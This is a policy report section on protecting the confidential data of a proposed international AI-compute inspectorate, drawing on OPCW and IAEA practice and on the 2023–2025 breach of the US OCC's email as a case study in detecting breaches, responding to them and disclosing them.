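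The draft treaty counts broken chips as working until the inspectorate has certified their destruction. The inspectorate could adapt this rule for its own disks by assuming that every old disk holds secrets until two people have signed for its destruction, and by reporting any missing disk to the inspected party as a possible leak.

The main argument against deletion is that evidence may become important later. A whistleblower might reveal a banned training run six years after it took place, when the logs that could confirm it have already been deleted. The OPCW presumably still has the old Syrian government's declarations and can compare them with the 100,000 documents from the new government. Short deletion deadlines therefore benefit a state that has cheated, but they also benefit an honest company that wants to protect its methods.

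A reasonable compromise is to make the data harder to open as it gets older. Analysts could read sensor data for the first year. The inspectorate could then keep it encrypted with a split key for four more years before destroying the key shares. A formal dispute would pause this schedule. To prevent a rival from opening a new dispute every year just to preserve the data, the pause should cover only the files named in the complaint and expire unless a review panel renews it.

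### Staff from rival countries

Compartments protect information only if the people with access are trustworthy, which an international body has difficulty establishing. It has no police force to check a candidate's finances or contacts. The candidate's own government could do this, but it is also the government most likely to have recruited the candidate as a spy. For example, a Chinese security check on a Chinese applicant would not reassure the United States, or vice versa.

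The inspected party could instead help decide which inspectors are sent. Under the draft treaty, both the inspected party and the party that requested the inspection would have to approve the inspectors sent to a suspected site, and the inspectorate would keep lists of approved people. If each side independently rejected 40 percent of a pool of 100 inspectors, 36 would remain. The most experienced inspectors might be among those rejected, as with the inspectors Iran refused.

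The inspectorate could also have an American and a Chinese employee work on each file together, so that neither can copy anything alone. This might work well for a French data center, but it would show both powers France's secrets. Two employees from countries without leading AI companies would be better there, if the inspectorate could find enough qualified people.

### The seven-year limit

The OPCW normally employs professional staff for no more than seven years. The limit covers nearly all professional staff except language staff, but not general service employees (OPCW, 2023). Such a limit frees up posts for people from more countries and means that a spy on the staff eventually has to leave.

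The drawback is that people who know the secrets keep leaving. The OPCW has about 100 inspectors, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues. If each stayed for seven years, about 14 would leave every year, and after 20 years there would be almost 290 former inspectors, compared with about 80 if each stayed for 25 years. Many go back to governments or companies that would find their knowledge useful. Andersson Sundén and colleagues write that the limit on tenure already causes a brain drain, and advise an AI inspectorate to learn from this.

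The OPCW has gradually made exceptions to the limit. The OPCW (2019) called rehiring former inspectors a "critical requirement to ensure continuity". The OPCW (2023) acknowledged that the limit might hamper its work and allowed extensions of up to three years for at most ten posts at a time. About 15 months later, the OPCW (2025) also allowed up to 20 former employees to return for a second term, normally after a break of at least three years, though the Director-General can waive the break. The inspectorate should vet returning staff again, because they may have spent the break working for a government or a company it inspects.

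Rotating staff between compartments also weakens the separation. An analyst who moves to a new compartment of ten records each year will have read 70 of the 200 records after seven years. Keeping analysts in one compartment avoids this, but they may become too friendly with the company they check.

An AI inspectorate could pay departing inspectors to stay out of the industry for two years. Andersson Sundén and colleagues put the cycle of AI progress at 6 to 24 months, so much of what an inspector knew about training methods would be outdated by then. If 14 inspectors left each year and each received $130,000 a year, the top of the current pay range at the IAEA and the OPCW, the cost would be about $3.6 million a year. AI specialists would probably demand several times more. The break would not protect building plans, which stay sensitive for as long as the building is in use.

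## Detecting a breach and living with its consequences

Even an inspectorate that compartmentalizes its data and guards its keys well should expect some data to be stolen. It may not discover the theft for years, because copying a file leaves the original in place.

### How a theft comes to light

Access logs list who opened which file and when, but an intruder with an administrator's account can normally delete the lines that record the intrusion. To make such deletions detectable, the software can add to each line a hash of the line before it, and the inspectorate can send the latest hash to several governments every hour. If the intruder deletes line 500 of 900, the hash in line 501 no longer matches the line before it. The intruder could recalculate all the later hashes, but the last one would then differ from the one the governments already have. The intruder could still easily change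 lines written since the last hash was sent, which cover at most an hour.

Such a log is reliable evidence, but someone still has to notice the theft in it, which is hard because a login with a stolen password looks ordinary. Decoy records help because nobody has a legitimate reason to open them. Suppose a store has 200 files, ten of them decoys that set off an alarm. A thief who copies everything will trigger it, and one who opens 20 files at random has about a 66 percent chance of doing so. A spy who wants one particular file probably won't open a decoy. A false record of a secret data center could cause a diplomatic crisis if it leaked, so an inspectorate should use dull decoys, such as an old password list.

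Individually marked copies of a report reveal a theft only when one of them turns up outside the organization. The copies can be marked by varying their wording, and a choice between two synonyms in each of ten places gives 1,024 versions. If the IAEA had marked its internal reports this way in 2004, it might have been able to tell whose copies ended up in the Tehran archive.

The known cases came to light as follows.

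| Case | What revealed it | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical security database, 2024 | The agency's own monitoring | Days |
| Yuliya Stepanova's anti-doping account, 2016 | The agency's own monitoring | Not published |
| Attempt on the OPCW, 2018 | Dutch military intelligence | None, stopped during the attempt |
| IAEA reports in Tehran, 2004 to 2006 | Israeli intelligence, by its own account | More than ten years |
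| US bank examiners' email, 2023 to 2025 | Microsoft, the email provider | About 21 months |
| Flaw in METR's public website, 2026 | An independent researcher | No theft found |
| IAEA server, 2012 | Publication by the thieves | Several months |
| Anti-doping accounts for the Rio Games, 2016 | Publication by the thieves | 18 days |
| OPCW paper on Douma, 2019 | Publication by a website | Unknown |
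| Visitors' USB drives at the IAEA, 2013 | Not disclosed | Unknown |

The victim's own monitoring is known to have caught the intruder in only two of these cases. The list probably exaggerates how often thieves publish what they take, because a spy who keeps quiet may never appear on it. But it still suggests that an inspectorate should make it easy for outsiders to report a problem.

### The bank examiners' email

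The bank examiners in the table work for the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), a national regulator. The OCC is not a treaty body, but its examiners also collect secrets from the institutions they inspect. The OCC supervises 1,040 banks, which hold about two thirds of all American bank assets.

In about May 2023, an intruder gained control of a service account, meant for use by software, that had administrator's rights over the OCC's email. The intruder used it to read examiners' mail until February 2025. SIFMA (2025) and three other financial industry associations wrote in a joint letter that the intruder probably had access to about 148,000 emails. Banking Dive reported that the emails came from more than 100 accounts, including those of senior deputy comptrollers.

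Microsoft alerted the OCC on February 11, 2025, after seeing the account interact with mailboxes in an unusual way. The logins came through a commercial VPN service. In a letter to bank chief executives, the OCC (2025) said it confirmed the intrusion the next day, disabled the account and brought in outside investigators. By April the investigators had established which mailboxes, messages and attachments the intruder had opened. The logs had therefore probably held this evidence for much of the 21 months.

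The OCC had been paying attention to security. A specialist company checked its on-premises network in March 2024 and found no sign of sophisticated intruders, according to the OCC's *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2025). The finding may have been correct, because the intruder was reading email in Microsoft's cloud. Auditors also gave the agency's security program the second-highest of five ratings for 2024.

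The first public notice was much too reassuring. On February 26, the OCC (2025) reported a "limited number" of affected accounts and "no indication of any impact to the financial sector at this time". On April 8, the OCC (2025) told Congress that the emails included highly sensitive information on banks' financial condition. Robertson, Bleiberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Banks limit information sharing with regulator after major breach* that some banks learned the extent of the breach only from the press. Banks also regularly send the OCC assessments of their own security weaknesses. In mid-April it was still unclear whether the intruder had obtained any of these, and nobody had publicly identified the intruder.

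Robertson and colleagues reported, citing anonymous sources, that JPMorgan Chase and Bank of New York Mellon had stopped sending the OCC information electronically. Bank of America reportedly did the same. Citigroup did not, and may have felt less free to refuse because it was under a special OCC order at the time, although a source told Banking Dive that it had not been sending classified information by email. The associations later confirmed in their letter that banks had disconnected from the OCC and paused transfers of sensitive data.

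David Weber, a former OCC enforcement lawyer, called this "a fundamental breakdown of the examination authority of the OCC". That seems too strong, since examiners working inside the banks kept their access. But the banks had decided for themselves which channels were safe, while some examiners still expected them to use the old ones. Carleton Goss, another former OCC lawyer, told Sagalow (2025) that the banks' position was not "crazy", because they also owe confidentiality to others. The alternatives included paper and flash drives. Both are slow, and flash drives can also leak, as visitors to the IAEA learned in 2013.

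In their June 2025 letter, the associations asked for a permanent change that would let banks keep their most sensitive data on their own systems, where examiners would read it. They also wanted regulators to report breaches within 72 hours, since banks have to report their own serious incidents within 36. They had concerns besides security as well. They complained about receiving an average of 100 requests for information before each examination, and they asked for fewer duplicate examinations.

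They got much of this in July 2026, when the three main federal bank regulators agreed to consider on-site review, direct viewing on a bank's systems, and redacted documents for highly sensitive material (Federal Reserve, FDIC and OCC, *Statement regarding Coordinated Federal Banking Agency Approach*, 2026). Examiners can still obtain a document for their records if their superiors approve. The American Bankers Association welcomed the plan (ABA Banking Journal, *Banking agencies promise new approach for handling sensitive information*, 2026).

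The regulators also promised notice within 72 hours, but that period starts only once an agency has reason to believe a breach occurred and has determined which banks it affects. In the 2025 case, the OCC was still working out which banks were affected two months after discovering the breach, so the 72 hours might not have begun. The promise is also not legally binding. *Regulators answered half of banks' data-security asks* (Pape, 2026) contrasts it with the banks' own 36-hour duty, which is a formal rule.

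Moving from email to a dedicated portal does not remove the risk. In February 2026, a researcher found and reported a flaw in the OCC's portal for banks. The OCC fixed the flaw the next day and suspended the affected systems (OCC, 2026). Staff then spent a weekend reviewing months of logs, and the OCC concluded that only the researcher had gained access (OCC, 2026). The agency has since begun to align its internal security rules with those it uses to examine banks, according to its *Cybersecurity and Financial System Resilience Report* (2026).

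### The response, step by step

No AI inspectorate exists, so the following steps adapt what the OCC did to the devices and records such a body would probably have.

The inspectorate first has to cut off the intruder. Technicians should copy the logs and memory of affected computers before cleaning them, or they may destroy evidence of what the intruder took. They should also leave the data center sensors running. If headquarters cannot safely receive readings, the sensors can store them on site under both sides' seals. The 400 sensors in the earlier example would produce about 17 gigabytes in 30 days, which fits on a cheap memory card.

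The next step is to decide which keys and credentials to replace. The OCC reset every credential in its Microsoft system, but an inspectorate would also have to consider the keys in its devices. If the intruder reached only headquarters, cameras that sign with their own private keys can keep those keys, because headquarters has only the matching public keys. The inspectorate would need to replace any key that a device shares with headquarters. If a key is split among several holders, they should renew their shares in case the intruder has one.

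If a thief has extracted a camera's private key, headquarters cannot safely replace the key over the network, because the thief could use the old one to introduce a false replacement. An inspector has to replace it in person, and headquarters should treat every picture taken since the suspected theft as doubtful.

The inspectorate then has to tell each affected party which of that party's information was exposed. The OCC offered banks a list of the email domains that appeared in the stolen messages, so each bank could look up what it had sent. An inspectorate could similarly give each party the titles and dates of its own exposed files, without revealing what the inspectorate holds on others. An operator could then repair any security weaknesses described in the files, and a whistleblower could take precautions.

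An intruder who could read the records may also have been able to change them. If the inspectorate has regularly given its members a hash of its archive, technicians can quickly confirm that older records are unchanged. Records from the time of the breach are harder to check, since the intruder may have changed them before anyone calculated a hash. Analysts have to compare them with the operator's copies, the devices' signatures and the laboratories' own results. An intruder would probably alter only a few findings, which a random check could easily miss, so analysts should start with the reports that cleared a suspicious site.

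A finding can also be wrong even if nobody has altered the record. If the inspected party read the questions before a visit, as Iran reportedly did with the Arak questions, its answers are much weaker evidence. The inspectorate should repeat such visits with new questions.

The last step is to return to normal monitoring without a gap. Technicians should install and test a new camera before removing the old one, and then collect the readings stored on site. The operator should switch off any chips that the inspectorate cannot monitor even locally, because a banned training run could finish within hours.

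### Immunity, the host state and compensation

International organizations are normally immune from lawsuits in national courts unless they waive their immunity. The host country's police may not enter their offices or seize their files without permission. These rules protect an inspectorate from pressure from its host, but they let it decide whether outsiders investigate a breach.

An inspectorate has no police or intelligence service, so it depends on its host for some kinds of protection. The Netherlands has to exercise "due diligence" in protecting the OPCW's headquarters. This requires reasonable effort rather than a guarantee, so a host that tried and failed to stop a break-in would probably not be liable.

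The host also controls much of what the other members learn. According to the OPCW, Dutch officials briefed its Director-General on October 4, 2018, about the operation they had stopped in April. They may have warned the organization privately earlier. A week after the briefing, the *Statement by the Delegation of the Netherlands* (2018) referred members of the OPCW's Executive Council to the defense minister's public letter instead of repeating its contents.

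Investigating a breach can expose the data again, because the investigators may have to read it. The OCC hired Mandiant and CrowdStrike, which are both American. China would hardly accept American companies searching a server full of Chinese secrets, and the United States would object to Chinese companies. An AI treaty should therefore name an investigation team in advance, perhaps from neutral countries, and both governments should approve it.

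A company whose secrets leak has little chance of compensation from the inspectorate. The OPCW's rules exclude liability, and even without such a rule, an inspectorate's immunity would block most lawsuits. The company can ask its government to complain, but the government may have other priorities.

The 1998 American law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention is a better model. It lets companies sue the US government for wrongful acts by OPCW inspectors, and the government can then try to recover the money from the foreign states or companies responsible. An AI treaty could require every member to pass a similar law. A company would still have to prove its loss, which is difficult when a rival might have developed the same training method independently.

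A common fund with fixed payments would avoid that problem. In the earlier example of an inspectorate with 200 facilities, four facilities' records leaked in an average year. If each company received $5 million, the fund would need $20 million a year. A $5 million payment would be far too little for a company that had lost a leading model, but the model's weights should not be at headquarters anyway. Because the member states would finance the fund, they would also have a reason to pay for better security.

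### The dispute over disclosure

An inspected party can protect itself only if it knows its data has been stolen. But an early warning may be wrong, may alert the intruder, and may give a government that dislikes inspections an excuse to suspend them. An inspectorate might therefore be tempted to wait until it knows exactly what happened.

The OCC case suggests that delaying disclosure makes matters worse. Banks cut their cooperation, but they also resented the regulator for playing down the breach. Sagalow reported that the slow communication itself eroded their trust. The evidence is not conclusive, because the banks learned of the delay and the seriousness of the theft at about the same time.

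A government can suspend inspections without a leak to justify it. Iran suspended cooperation with the IAEA under a July 2025 law, after Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites. Xinhua's *Iran says improved cooperation with IAEA unlikely under current circumstances* (2026) reports that Iran cited security concerns and the agency's failure to condemn the attacks.

Confidentiality can still become an additional grievance. In November 2026, Iran told the IAEA that talks on monitoring could not proceed while the United States was threatening further attacks. It also objected to an American reward of up to $20 million for information on its nuclear program, and stressed that the agency's information must not be "disclosed, misused or exploited". Liechtenstein (2026) reported this for the Associated Press in *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed*, using a confidential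 IAEA report that had itself been leaked. A theft of inspection data would have given Iran a stronger argument, but concealing it would have been risky because the thief could have published the data at any time.

A breached organization should probably warn the affected parties privately within a few days, say clearly what is still unknown, and inform the public later. It should not say in the first notice that there is no sign of harm if nobody has read the stolen files yet.

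### Terms for reduced monitoring

A treaty could make suspension less likely by giving inspected parties a milder response. The banks' proposals are a useful starting point. SIFMA's *Strengthening Sensitive Data Sharing Practices Between Supervised Institutions and Financial Regulators* (2026) lists ways to show a regulator information without handing over the file, including on-site reading, screen-sharing, excerpts, summaries and oral briefings.

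Not all of these would work for arms control. An inspector can check a training log on the operator's own screen, at least for a while, but an oral briefing gives the inspector nothing to verify. SIFMA also wants banks to keep the locations of their data centers to themselves, but an AI inspectorate could hardly work without knowing where the data centers are.

An AI treaty might include these terms:

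- The inspectorate must warn an affected party within 72 hours of having good reason to suspect a leak, even if it does not yet know what the thief took.
- The party may then stop sending its data to headquarters and make it available on site instead. It may not switch off the sensors, break the seals or exclude inspectors.
- Normal transfers resume after 30 days unless a technical panel, appointed in advance, finds that the inspectorate's systems are still unsafe.
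- If the party refuses even the reduced monitoring, it must shut down the chips concerned until monitoring resumes.

The panel matters because the two sides may disagree about when the danger is over, and a state that could set its own standard might never be satisfied. The OCC gave banks independent assurances about some of its systems, but the banks wanted to apply their own standards before reconnecting.

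The 30-day limit would be too short for some breaches, since the OCC took almost two months to recognize how serious its own breach was. The panel could extend the limit a month at a time, so that the inspectorate would have to keep showing progress. In the meantime, on-site readings would preserve most of the evidence, although headquarters would receive alarms later than usual.

None of this would force a determined government to cooperate. After the bombing, the IAEA encouraged Iran to consider "technical and gradual measures" that would let inspectors return, but Iran still kept them away from the damaged sites. Inspectors were able to inspect the Bushehr nuclear power plant in September 2026, so a country can close its most sensitive sites without ending inspections everywhere. An AI treaty should allow for this by limiting any restriction to the facilities whose data leaked. The inspectorate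 and the operators should also practice the switch to on-site storage once a year, because a full memory card or a missing key could otherwise cause the gap the arrangement is meant to prevent.
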